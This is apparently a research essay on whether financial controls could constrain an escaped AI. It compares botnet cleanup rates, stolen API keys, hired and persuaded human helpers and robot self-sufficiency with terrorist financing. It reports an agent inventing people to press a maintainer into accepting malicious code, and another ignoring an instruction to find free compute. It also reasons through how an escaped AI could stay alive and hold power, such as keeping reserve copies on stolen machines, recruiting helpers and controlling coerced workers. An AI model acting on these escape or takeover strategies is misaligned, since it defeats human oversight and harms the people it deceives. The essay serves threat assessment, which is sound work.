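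So the disagreement is mostly about the forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, which could come true even if the critics are right about what the experiments failed to show. However, a more capable model would not make a TV box any faster. It might need fewer tokens to do the same work, but it would have to need several hundred times fewer for the box to match a cheap rented card.

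### Can people remove the copies fast enough?

Zhou and Freeman expect that a rogue AI population on household devices would double every few days and be hard to shut down because it would have no central point. Its survival would depend on how quickly people cleaned the devices. They cite Mirai, a botnet of routers and cameras. When an internet provider quarantined customers with Mirai infections and told them why, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when it did not notify customers.

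If the cleaning happened at a steady rate, 92% in 14 days means that the number of infected devices halved every 3.8 days, and 74% means that it halved every 7.2 days. These can be set against the speed of spreading:

net doublings per day = 1/doubling time − 1/halving time

If nobody interfered, an AI that doubles every five days would grow by 0.20 doublings per day. With a halving time of 3.8 days, its net growth is 0.20 − 0.26 = −0.06, so the population halves about every 17 days. With a halving time of 7.2 days, its net growth is 0.20 − 0.14 = 0.06, so the population doubles about every 16 days. In this example, whether customers are told that they have a problem decides whether the AI spreads or dies out.

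The result depends on cleaned devices staying clean and on most internet providers taking part. Neither is certain, and an AI that learned to infect faster hardware could double more quickly. But money doesn't enter the calculation, because an AI on household devices pays no rent and the owners unknowingly pay for its electricity. Freezing its funds would change neither the doubling time nor the halving time.

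### Running up someone else's bill

An AI can also use a model without having any hardware. Developers sell access to their models through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. They identify each customer by a secret code called a key. Anyone who has the key can use the model, and the developer bills the customer it belongs to.

Agents already look for other ways to get access when their own runs out. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use an older OpenAI model through an account that turned out to have no credit left. It searched the internet for someone offering a free model and used that instead. The agent stole nothing, but it got round a lack of funds by ignoring an instruction.

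Zhou and Freeman mention key theft and fraud as ways future AI systems might get compute. They suggest that slow copies on household devices could be an early sign of faster ones that steal keys effectively, and Cybernews quotes them on the possibility of a model that "scams people for compute credits". These are forecasts that neither experiment tested.

The value of a stolen key depends on the customer's spending limit and on how soon the customer notices. One of the agents that build or die rented out had spent $11 a day on a Claude model. At that rate, a key with a limit of $3,000 a month would support about nine agents. A key with no limit could support thousands until the customer saw the bill or the developer noticed the jump in use.

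A stolen API key is much like stolen money that can be spent only with the developer that issued the key. It is easier to cancel than money in a cryptocurrency wallet, because the developer can disable it at once. The developer can also see every request, so it might detect the AI as well as the theft. The key gives access to the developer's model, which an escaped AI with different weights could use as a tool but not to run copies of itself.

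Here, financial controls still limit an AI that pays for nothing. A low spending limit, or a warning when a bill rises suddenly, restricts how much compute it can steal, but these controls have to be on the victim's account because the thief has none.

### When stealing would be better than renting

The rent that an AI avoids is a rough measure of how useful stolen compute would be to it.

| Compute taken | Rent avoided | What would probably run out first |
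|---|---|---|
| About 40 of the developer's processors | $120 to $275 an hour | Time before the company notices |
| An outside server with one A100 | $1 to $2 an hour | Servers that are both suitable and vulnerable |
| 15 TV boxes | A tenth of a cent an hour | Speed and memory |
| A stolen key | Up to the customer's spending limit | Time before the customer or developer notices |

For an AI that runs a small model and has some income, theft saves very little. It could rent a gaming card for about $2,400 a year and attract less attention than it would by breaking into servers. Stealing makes more sense for an AI with no income, or with money that no seller will take.

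Stealing compute would also be tempting for an AI that wanted to grow beyond a few hundred processors, because at that scale sellers start to ask for long contracts and guarantors. But processors are mostly found in such numbers in data centres with staff, logs and paying customers. METR's findings suggest that agents in early 2026 could not have kept control of a large share of a data centre while people were looking for them. An AI with a better model and better judgement might be able to. Until then, stolen compute seems more likely to keep a small system running than to support a large one.

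An AI could keep a few copies on stolen machines as a reserve and rent faster servers for its main work. Cutting off its money would then stop the main work but not the AI, which could wait on the slower stolen machines until it found another source of income. The reserve would only need to store the weights and be able to start again.

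## Would it run short of human help or physical access before money?

Servers need technicians to replace failed parts and electricians to maintain the power supply. An AI that rents a GLM-5.2 server pays for this work as part of the $24 an hour, and if an AI steals compute, the owner pays for it. The AI doesn't have to recruit anyone in either case, so an AI that sought only to keep running would probably run out of money or hardware before it ran out of human help.

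When the AI wants something done outside a data centre, it has to find people and get them to agree, and paying them is only one way to do that.

### What money can buy in the physical world

The table lists the main things that software cannot do alone. The speeds in the last column are rough judgements, except the time to build a chip factory, which comes from CNAS's account of the chip shortage.

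| Need | Does money buy it? | Who has to agree? | How fast could it grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving goods and running errands | Yes, cheaply | One worker, who may not know the purpose | Within days |
| Installing and repairing machines | Yes, at skilled wages | Technicians and the owner of the site | Over weeks or months |
| Entering guarded places | Sometimes | An insider, or whoever controls entry | One insider at a time |
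| Making chips | Only as a place in a queue | Chip makers, their suppliers and governments | Two to four years per factory |
| Supplying electricity | Yes for a few servers, slowly for a large site | A utility, and local authorities for a large site | At once for a few servers, over years for a large site |

Errands and repairs are the easiest kinds of human help to buy. Couriers, electricians and machine shops take orders by email from customers they never meet, so an AI with a means of payment could hire them much as a small company does.

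A guarded building is harder to get into because the people who control entry don't sell access. The AI would have to bribe an employee, deceive one or get a helper hired. All of these take time, and any of them could lead someone to call the police. A larger bribe might persuade a reluctant employee but make an honest one more suspicious.

Even unlimited money would buy very few extra chips in the short run. An AI that ordered its own chip factory would wait years for it and compete with every chip company for machines and engineers.

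Whether electricity would be a constraint depends on scale. At two kilowatts per processor, a GLM-5.2 server draws 16 kilowatts, about as much as 13 American homes use on average. The hundred thousand processors needed to train a frontier successor draw 200 megawatts, the output of a medium-sized power station. An AI that rented those processors would leave the power supply to their owner. If it wanted its own site, it would need a utility to connect the site and officials to approve it, and a higher fee would not make either act much faster.

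### Hired hands

Money matters more for hired workers than for any other kind of human help, because they need wages. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people, advertises more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries, though a profile only shows that somebody signed up.

There is far less evidence of finished work. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings that were public on February 20, which offered 12,049 places for workers. The paper gives inconsistent totals for places filled, from about 100 to 295, but even the highest is under 3% of the places offered. Of the 37 listings marked "completed", 35 showed no worker hired. One of the two researchers followed an Instagram page as a listing asked and sent in proof, but was neither accepted nor paid. A reporter was no more successful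 earlier in February, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

By the end of May the site had more than three times as many public listings. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) found 980 listings on RentAHuman, one on the rival site Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans, another rival. Requesters had already cancelled more than half of them. Of the 779 listings left after he removed advertisements and other posts that offered no task, 48.5% required somebody to act in the physical world. He saw only the listings, so he could not tell how many of these tasks anyone had done or been paid for.

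The jobs people are known to have done look more like publicity than business. In Tokyo and Budapest, workers stood in the street with signs announcing that an AI had hired them. Antena 3's *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni*, a Romanian report based on the technology site Futurism, describes an agent that hired a man in Mexico to release a captive lobster into the sea. The agent's human operators supervised throughout and described to it the photographs and videos it couldn't interpret directly. They say the agent made most of the decisions, including which of dozens of applicants to hire. After two days' work the system showed a payment, but the man said he had received nothing. As late as October, Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, called the platform's success symbolic for now.

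RentAHuman had plenty of people willing to work but too few customers who followed through. Listings in February drew a median of 29 applications each, and the median pay was $25 per worker. Low pay and a surplus of applicants are standard economic signs that simple labour was nowhere near being a binding constraint. Work in a particular place may be an exception. About 92% of the February listings allowed remote work, so they provide little evidence about whether an AI could find someone near a given building on a given afternoon.

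Few of these workers could have known who was hiring them. Mehta and Deshkumar found that about a third of the listings were posted through software rather than the website, which does not prove that an AI wrote them. The platform labelled almost every requester "human", including all those who posted through software. Some listings were for help with fraud, and one for opening online accounts in bulk received 87 applications. This suggests that an AI could find applicants for minor wrongdoing on the open web. However, applying is a much smaller step than carrying out a crime, and some applicants may not have realised what the accounts were for.

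An AI that hires people also has to check that the work is done, without being able to inspect it in person. YeckehZaare found that 37% of the tasks required a photograph as proof and 31% required proof of the worker's identity. Photographs are easy to fake, and an AI that had paid for a false one could not take the worker to court. It could send a second worker to check on the first, but that would double the wage bill and let another person see what it was doing.

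Wages for small tasks are a minor expense. One $25 errand a day costs about $9,100 a year, or 4% of the lower estimate for renting a GLM-5.2 server. But a full-time worker at $30 an hour costs about $60,000 a year, so a hundred cost $6 million, enough to rent 28 such servers. An AI that wanted to build something large would therefore need money mainly to pay people, and money could well be its binding constraint.

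### Helpers who work for nothing

An AI that could talk people into helping would not have to pay them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI models with human persuaders, covering almost 19,000 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. In a typical 14-minute conversation, AI moved people's opinions on British policy 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did.

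The last experiment measured what people did rather than what they thought. Each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, while professional fundraisers from a firm that had run campaigns for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

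Giving 21 pence to a respected charity is very different from helping a rogue AI. The participants had volunteered for a paid study, and donating a bonus they had just received was legal and carried no risk. Hackenburg and colleagues say the effect of larger stakes is an open question. The experiments show that AI can persuade a willing listener to do a small favour more often than a trained person can, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it could persuade someone to risk prison.

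The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If it faded steadily over ten months, it halved about every three and a half months. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. An AI could keep talking to its helpers, and money would not stop it, because 14 minutes of conversation costs 12 to 27 cents for one agent on a shared GLM-5.2 server. But nobody has tested whether repeated conversations keep people persuaded or keep them working.

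The AI seems to have won by packing in information, writing 294 words per message with almost no delay. When the researchers made its messages as short and slow as the debaters' own, it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. An AI posing as a person would presumably have to write like one, and would then be only about as persuasive as a very good human debater, though it could hold far more conversations than a human could.

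Numbers help when the AI is looking for a rare kind of person. If 48 agents each hold six ten-minute conversations an hour, they get through about 6,900 a day. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would agree to something seriously wrong. The AI would find one roughly every day and a half. But if one person in 1,000 reported the approach, it would also cause ten reports for every recruit:

reports per recruit = share who report / share who agree

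More conversations would speed up both without changing the ratio. The AI could improve the ratio only by choosing its targets better or asking for less. Either way, it would run short of people who stay silent long before it ran short of money for conversations.

People can help an AI that deceives them without sympathizing with it, and they may see nothing to report. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found a real attempt at this in July 2026. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, says that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to place malicious code in a public software project during a cybersecurity exercise. The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

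AISI had given the agent internet access and switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the agent believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules. AISI found actions outside the rules in 10 of 122 runs, most of them in one sustained effort, and could not tell how far the agent thought the situation was fictional. The incident shows that a current model may try to deceive a stranger without being told to. We can't infer much from it about how often such attempts would succeed, although AISI thought that only human vigilance had kept several of them from working.

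The agent sought a single approval, which would have taken the maintainer a moment. Deception suits such requests because the helper has little time to think and the task looks routine. It works much less well for long projects, since a person who works on something for months sees more of it and talks to other people about it. An AI could divide a project into harmless-looking pieces and give each to a different helper, but someone would have to put the pieces together, and that person would be the hardest to deceive.

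### Can an AI's instructions replace skill?

Some physical work takes practised manual skill, which a willing helper may lack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could make up for this. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model how a biologist produces a virus from its genetic sequence. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the web, and the other 76 to have only the web.

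Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI hindered participants. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

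On one of the separate tasks, 69% of people with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% without it, and the AI group got further through almost every stage of the work. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So mid-2025 models probably helped beginners a little but did not make them competent technicians.

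Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements. Yet more than half of the people without AI succeeded at growing cells, which experts had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. The participants struggled more with a task in which the models often gave wrong answers about what materials to use. Later models may well make fewer such mistakes, but it is less clear whether they would also help with dexterity. A model that watched through a camera could help in ways that hardly any participant tried, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

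The trial can't support a claim about what a 2026 model could do, because GPT-5 reached the participants only about two weeks before the end, and models released after August 2025 came too late to be included. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

It is also too generous to the AI, because the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and took their materials from its stores. A rogue AI would have to find its own laboratory and materials. It could pay for some of this, but suppliers and landlords would have to agree to deal with it.

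An AI with money could hire trained people instead of coaching beginners. Trained people would do better work but would also be more likely to recognise a dangerous project and report it. Money and trained staff don't guarantee success either, as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo found when it tried to make weapons. For a single harmful act that needs a laboratory, a willing skilled person would probably be harder to find than the money to pay one.

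### Would lasting power require an economy without people?

An AI that defeated everyone who opposed it would still need chips and electricity. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made this point in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She proposed watching for a "self-sufficient" AI population, meaning AI systems with enough robots, factories and power stations to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died.

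She argues that because chips fail and power lines come down, a population of AIs would need somebody to make repairs just to keep running. It could grow for a while by making better use of existing hardware, but after that it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, and build new chips, along with facilities to house and power them. An AI that intended to do without people would have to be able to do all this first, because if it killed everyone before then, it would also be killing itself.

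Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he allows a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of Cotra and Lee's disagreement is about robots. Cotra says manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots that aren't very useful yet, and she suspects software limits them more than hardware does. If so, better AI could quickly make many existing robots useful. Lee thinks the hardware is a serious problem too. He says human hands have far better touch and control, and a prototype can't replace a worker if its battery lasts an hour or two and it needs repair after a few days. He cites a company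 whose delivery robots already worked well when he first wrote about them. Six years later, the company had grown a great deal, but its robots still weren't everywhere.

A simple projection shows how much depends on when the growth starts. Cotra's guess is that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. If factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and double production every year, the total after n years is

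10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

which reaches ten million in ten years, provided that no robot wears out. That is close to Cotra's timetable. If it takes another ten years to design a robot worth counting, the same growth reaches ten million in twenty. And if each robot lasts only a year, the number in working order at the end of the tenth year is about five million, half the total. Lee's worry about repairs therefore affects the date less than his worry about hands does, unless robots break down within weeks.

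Making chips also takes know-how. Lee thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the chip factories if everyone in the industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge, because automating chip production would be very profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. The laboratory trial gives Lee some support, since written advice helped beginners so little. But those beginners had only eight weeks and mid-2025 models, while Cotra is talking about systems that do not exist yet.

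Cotra thinks a vastly more intelligent AI might get around the need for robots by designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves from common materials. Lee doubts that intelligence alone would produce such machines quickly. In Cotra's version, the AI would begin by directing people and robots in laboratories, so it would still need willing people and access to equipment at the start.

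Money has little effect on most of these dates. It can pay for more robot factories once somebody has a working design, but obtaining knowledge that exists only in a technician's head requires that technician's help. An AI seeking self-sufficiency would probably do better to let robot and chip companies continue automating themselves, since they are already spending heavily on it and have customers to pay for it.

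### Working through people

Human rulers depend on other people for physical work such as repairing power stations, and dictators have stayed in power for decades because enough people obeyed them. Cotra accepts that AI systems might take control of the world and keep it while people still did essential physical work. An AI would then need to be self-sufficient only if it wanted to get rid of people rather than govern them.

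Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could outnumber people and command more resources, since running a copy costs so much less than training the original. These copies would have no bodies, but they could plan and give orders. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing a podcast interview about a future robot economy, describes an intermediate step in which AI coaches unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones. Cotra and Lee discuss a similar arrangement in which workers wear cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this might be possible a decade or more before robots could replace people, although he hopes workers wouldn't put up with it.

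Cotra and Lee disagree about how many human workers an AI would need. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand people could be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks the number would be far higher because the work is scattered. If an AI needs metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the 1% of the job that its robots can't.

An AI that left the economy running would have a much smaller task than either of them describes. The tens of millions of people who sustain today's AI also supply everyone else, and all of those customers pay their wages. An AI that rents 100,000 processors pays for about 0.5% of the world's AI compute and so for a similarly small share of the labour behind it. If it drove everyone else out of the market, it would have to organise and pay for the whole supply chain. An AI that can't yet replace people therefore has a strong practical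 reason to keep the ordinary economy going.

A rogue AI could gain support the way institutions do, by being useful. A government or company that relied on an AI for accounts, planning and security might find it very disruptive to switch the AI off, even after its managers began to distrust it. Five companies own most of the world's AI processors, so a few executives who believed they needed the AI could give it more compute than it could rent. The AI might not have to pay anyone for this support, and some of its helpers might be paying for its services.

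But the AI would also be vulnerable to the people it depended on. Workers who maintain the power supply could cut it, and soldiers and officials could change sides. To hold power through people, the AI would need many of them to keep cooperating, and neither a 14-minute conversation nor a $25 errand tests that. Money would help keep their cooperation, as it does for human rulers, as long as people were willing to accept it.

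The number of people an AI needs also affects how it could control them. If it needs tens of millions, it has to keep a whole economy working, and a general refusal to cooperate would stop it. Cotra points out that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. An AI could house a thousand people in one place and guard them. Paying each of them a million dollars a year would cost $1 billion a year, less than half the cost of renting the hundred thousand processors.

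## What happened when governments cut off money to human groups?

The closest evidence on how cutting off a rogue AI's money might work comes from terrorist groups, criminals and states under sanctions. Much of it is hard to interpret because a group that loses its money often loses territory and leaders in the same months. The effect of money is easier to separate from other limits in a few cases: attackers who needed very little money, a rich sect whose biological weapons didn't work, and a terrorist group with a payroll as large as a state's.

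### Attacks that cost very little

*Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, by Roth, Greenburg and Wille, staff of the US commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, estimates that Al-Qaeda spent between $400,000 and $500,000 on them. That would rent a GLM-5.2 server for one or two years. Al-Qaeda raised about $30 million a year at the time, so the plot, which lasted nearly two years, took less than 1% of its income over that time. A few days before the attacks, the hijackers returned about $26,000 to a man in the United Arab Emirates who handled their money. They had bought everything they needed, so more money would not have helped the plot.

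Reason's *Terror on a Budget* reports that the 9/11 Commission's staff thought al-Qaeda could easily have replaced any single source of funds that dried up. Their estimate of the plot's cost leaves out the camps where al-Qaeda chose and trained the hijackers because, the staff explained, the camps existed independently of the plot. It also leaves out about $20 million a year in support for the Taliban, who sheltered al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. If governments had cut al-Qaeda's income by 99% for two years, the remaining $600,000 would still have covered the plot, but al-Qaeda could no longer have supported the Taliban or run its camps on the same scale.

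Attackers in Europe needed even less money. *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015) studied 40 cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. It used court documents and press reports to estimate what each cell spent on travel, training, weapons, vehicles and premises, excluding ordinary living costs.

| Estimated cost | Number of plots |
|---|---|
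| Nothing yet spent when the authorities stopped it | 3 |
| Under $100 | 3 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 4 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 20 |
| $10,000 to $20,000 | 5 |
| Over $20,000 | 3 |
| No estimate possible | 2 |

Oftedal concludes that three quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000. Her count includes three plots that had not yet cost anything, but the share is still 77% (27 out of 35) without those and the two she could not estimate. However, for plots that the authorities disrupted, she counted only what the cell had already spent, and the finished attacks would have cost more. Estimates for a single attack can also differ widely. The Washington Institute's *Follow the Money* (2008) puts the cost of the 2004 Madrid train bombings at about $10,000, while Oftedal puts it above $20,000.

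Even these small sums were sometimes hard to find. In almost a third of the cases, Oftedal found explicit references to a cell or its members being short of money. In an intercepted phone call, one plotter who had gone to Sarajevo to get weapons told acquaintances in Denmark that they needed more money. Oftedal chose only cells with well-documented plans, so her sample leaves out people who gave up early. We therefore can't tell from her study how many attacks a lack of money prevented.

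Financial controls may well have changed how terrorist cells paid for their attacks. All five cells from before 2001 had at least some money from terrorist organisations abroad or their European support networks. Between 2008 and 2013, 61% of cells funded themselves entirely, from sources such as wages, savings or petty crime. Oftedal considers the tighter controls after 2001 a likely reason, although with so few cells she can show only a correlation. Self-funded cells tended to be smaller and to plan simpler attacks, but they were harder to detect.

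### Money without skill

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, when it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. Earlier in the 1990s it had also tried to make biological weapons. Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the sect was willing to spend millions of dollars on its unconventional weapons and built substantial facilities for them. Yet its biological programme appears to have harmed nobody, and even members who accidentally exposed themselves reported no ill effects.

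Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with leading members, some of them on death row. The head of the biological work had studied virology at doctoral level but lacked practical experience with bacteria. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explains that such work requires a "hands-on feel", while he thinks formal training is more useful for chemical weapons.

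The sect lacked skill, trusted people and safe suppliers, and its money was of little use in getting them. With more money, it would probably have built larger facilities for a process that did not work. It could in principle have hired better specialists, but it would have had to trust them. About a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out its crimes, while ordinary members often helped without knowing what they were doing. Bleek thinks the sect also avoided legitimate suppliers for fear that someone could trace an order to it after an attack.

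One unusual case can support only a modest conclusion. Bleek attributes the failure as much to the sect's bungling and short attention span as to the difficulty of the task, and a more patient group might have used the same money better. The sect also failed to gain power lawfully. It spent millions of dollars on Japan's 1990 parliamentary election and received very few votes.

### A payroll to meet

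Islamic State ruled six to eight million people in Iraq and Syria in 2014, and had to pay for fighters, schools, hospitals and street cleaners. *Don't Follow the Money* (Neumann, 2017) uses the group as an example of how little bank controls can do against an organisation that raises money on its own territory. Neumann reports that the group's budget rose from less than $500 million in 2013 to $1.9 billion in 2014, with 90% of that coming from land it had just captured. It looted banks and shops, taxed trade and sold oil, which brought in $1 million to $3 million a day at the peak.

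From October 2015, a US-led coalition attacked Islamic State's oil facilities, transport and stores of cash. In January 2016, American bombs destroyed tens of millions of dollars in one day. By November, the group had lost about 90% of its oil wells, 62% of its territory in Iraq and 30% in Syria, and its budget for the year was below $1 billion. All the budget figures are rough. For 2015, Neumann gives up to $1.7 billion, while CNAS's *Following the Money* (2017) gives $2 billion.

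The loss of income had visible effects. *Counter-Daesh Financing Has Been a Convenient Distraction*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes cuts in fighters' pay and the disappearance of the welfare and services that the group's propaganda had promised. The group was almost certainly short of money, since it cut pay in the middle of a war. Neumann thinks the shortage weakened it militarily and made its ideology less attractive. The coalition took land, oil and cash at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each loss mattered.

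Ordinary financial measures contributed too. Iraq stopped paying civil servants in areas ruled by Islamic State, which could tax their salaries, and barred money changers there from its auctions of US dollars. But the group could still look for other income. Bauer (2018) told a US congressional committee that the group might resume kidnapping for ransom as aid workers returned to areas it had lost.

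None of this stopped cheap attacks in Europe. In July 2016, a man killed 86 people in Nice with a truck he had rented for about $300.

The difference between these cases lies largely in recurring costs. An organisation that loses income can live on its savings for a while:

time until it must make cuts = savings / (spending − remaining income)

If a group spends $10 million a month, still receives $4 million a month and has $12 million saved, it can last two months. A cell that has already bought its weapons and lives on its members' wages has no such deadline. Cutting off money therefore hurts organisations with large, regular bills much more than it hurts small plots. It might still prevent a small plot if it happened before the cell had bought what it needed.

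### A state that steals

North Korea could in principle show whether money or controlled goods matters more, because governments have restricted both. The United Nations banned sales of many weapons-related goods to North Korea in 2006, and in 2016 and 2017 it banned most of the country's main exports. North Korea found other income. The FBI said North Korea stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. UN experts estimated in 2024 that its IT workers, many of whom take remote jobs under false identities, earned $250 million to $600 million a year.

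Two months after the Bybit theft, the exchange's chief executive said about 69% of the money was still traceable but less than 4% was frozen. The full amount stolen would slightly exceed the upper estimate of the cost of training a frontier successor, although a thief would lose part of it when exchanging it for ordinary money.

It is harder to tell what limited the weapons themselves. North Korea kept testing more advanced missiles after it lost its main legal exports, so the loss of income did not stop the programme. But the stolen cryptocurrency may have made up for the lost exports, and a dictatorship can protect its weapons budget by making civilians live on less. North Korea has also repeatedly tried to get controlled machinery and materials abroad. Its attempts to evade restrictions on both money and goods suggest that more of either would have helped the programme, but they don't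 show which would have helped more.

### How much criminal money do controls stop?

Governments intercept only a tiny part of the world's criminal money. *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (Pietschmann and Walker, 2011), a report for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, estimated that crime brought in about $2.1 trillion in 2009. About $1.6 trillion of that was available for laundering, which means moving it through the financial system to hide its origin. The report concluded that authorities seized or froze much less than 1% of laundered money, probably around 0.2%, which would be about $3.2 billion.

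Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, put the rate even lower, at less than 0.1%. According to the underlying figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercepted about $3 billion out of $3 trillion, while banks and other businesses bore costs of more than $300 billion. That is over $100 in business costs for every dollar taken from criminals. The two rates differ mostly because the researchers divided similar amounts of recovered money by different totals.

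Those totals are unreliable because criminals do not report their income. Pietschmann and Walker say that every method of estimating it has biases or large gaps in the data. Pol calls the data "poorly validated" and accepts that his findings can't be definitive. But even if Pietschmann and Walker had overestimated laundered money five times over, the share intercepted would still be only 1%.

It is less clear how well such a rate measures whether controls work. Pol's earlier paper, *Uncomfortable truths*, used it as a temporary stand-in for effectiveness. The legal site Lawfare argues that the amount of assets seized is a poor measure of terrorists' finances. If a wealthy sympathiser doesn't donate because he fears sanctions, the controls have worked even though no authority has seized anything.

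Controls can also make money more expensive to use. In the earlier growth example, a server earned $30 an hour and cost $20, and the AI's fleet doubled every 14 days. Confiscating 0.2% of revenue would take six cents an hour from each server and delay each doubling by about two hours. But if avoiding the controls cost the AI 15% of its revenue in fees and losses, its profit per server would fall from $10 to $5.50 an hour and the fleet would take 26 days to double. The 15% is an invented figure, but the example shows that controls which seize almost nothing could still slow an AI down if its profit margin were thin.

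### Starving a group or finding its members

Neumann concluded that the war on terrorist financing had failed. By 2015, governments around the world had frozen less than $60 million in terrorist assets, a small fraction of Islamic State's budget for that year alone. He said the effort failed because banks can't recognise terrorists whose names they don't have, and because much of the money never reaches a bank. In remarks published by his institute, ICSR, he said Islamic State made most of its transactions in cash because most people in Syria and Iraq had no bank account.

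He also thought the controls did harm. Banks that feared penalties closed the accounts of refugees and charities, and by 2017 practically no Western bank offered transfers to Somalia, where 40% of people depended on money from abroad. Many migrants turned to informal networks that require little identification and keep no central records, which made it easier to move money unseen.

Matthew Levitt and Katherine Bauer, who had both worked on terrorist finance at the US Treasury, replied to Neumann in the Foreign Affairs article *Can Bankers Fight Terrorism*. They agreed that governments would never bankrupt terrorism but thought he had overlooked the best use of financial data, which is to find people. They wrote that in 2003, payments between a suspected al-Qaeda member and an unknown person in Southeast Asia helped the United States track down Riduan Isamuddin, the suspected organiser of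 the Bali bombing. Financial records had also helped the coalition choose which Islamic State facilities to bomb. They thought cutting off money sometimes worked too. The militant group Abu Sayyaf reportedly dropped a plan to bomb targets in Manila in 2006 because it lacked funds.

Neumann answered that these were anecdotes and that none of his critics had offered systematic evidence. He did not dispute that records could be valuable, especially after an attack, but he doubted that this justified making banks search through millions of ordinary payments for a few suspicious ones.

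More than a decade before Levitt and Bauer, Roth and colleagues on the commission's staff had reached much the same view. They wrote that cutting off al-Qaeda's money completely had been "essentially impossible", but that tracking it had proved a very effective way to find its members and disrupt plots. Neither they nor Levitt and Bauer show how often tracking fails.

Oftedal's sample offers a little systematic evidence. Of the cells that lived entirely on their own income, 53% carried out their attacks, compared with 21% of those with outside support, which works out at 10 of 19 and 4 of 19. She thinks part of the reason is that a payment from a known terrorist gives investigators a link to follow. The cells with outside support were also larger and planned more complicated attacks, which offer more chances to make mistakes, so money can explain only part of a gap of six cells. (Neumann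 cites her study for the claim that over 90% of cells were "self-funded", but that is roughly the share that had any income of their own. Only 47% relied on it entirely.)

So the two sides mainly disagree about cost. Both accept that records can identify people and that no government can cut off every group's money. They have not settled how much of the useful information would exist without the expensive rules that make banks identify and watch all their customers, and nobody in the exchange has measured it.

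Any effect of cutting off money lasts only if governments keep up the effort. ICCT (2022), a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, reports that over the previous decade terrorists found new ways to raise money and returned to some old ones, including abusing charities, that authorities had effectively curtailed for a time.

### How far does the comparison with an AI hold?

Like Islamic State, an escaped AI that rents its compute has to keep paying bills. It has no families to support and pays wages only to people it hires, but renting a GLM-5.2 server costs $24 an hour. With $50,000 saved and no income, it could pay for about 87 days. Islamic State could cut its fighters' pay and appeal to their beliefs, but an AI that stopped paying couldn't rely on similar loyalty from a cloud company.

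Running out of money would do less lasting damage to the AI than to a human group, though. Unpaid members of a human group need to eat, and some leave for good. The AI could keep its weights in cheap storage and start again later. Cutting off money would therefore stop an AI faster than a human group, but defenders might have to keep it cut off for as long as a copy existed.

The harm from losing income also depends on how much a group or an AI needs to spend. Al-Qaeda's $30 million a year would rent between 60 and 140 GLM-5.2 servers. An AI with ten thousand processors would spend $263 million to $600 million a year, more than al-Qaeda but less than Islamic State, and a sudden loss of income would hurt it badly. An AI with a single server would spend closer to the cost of one large terrorist plot, and it could raise that from many small sources, as Europe's self-financed cells did.

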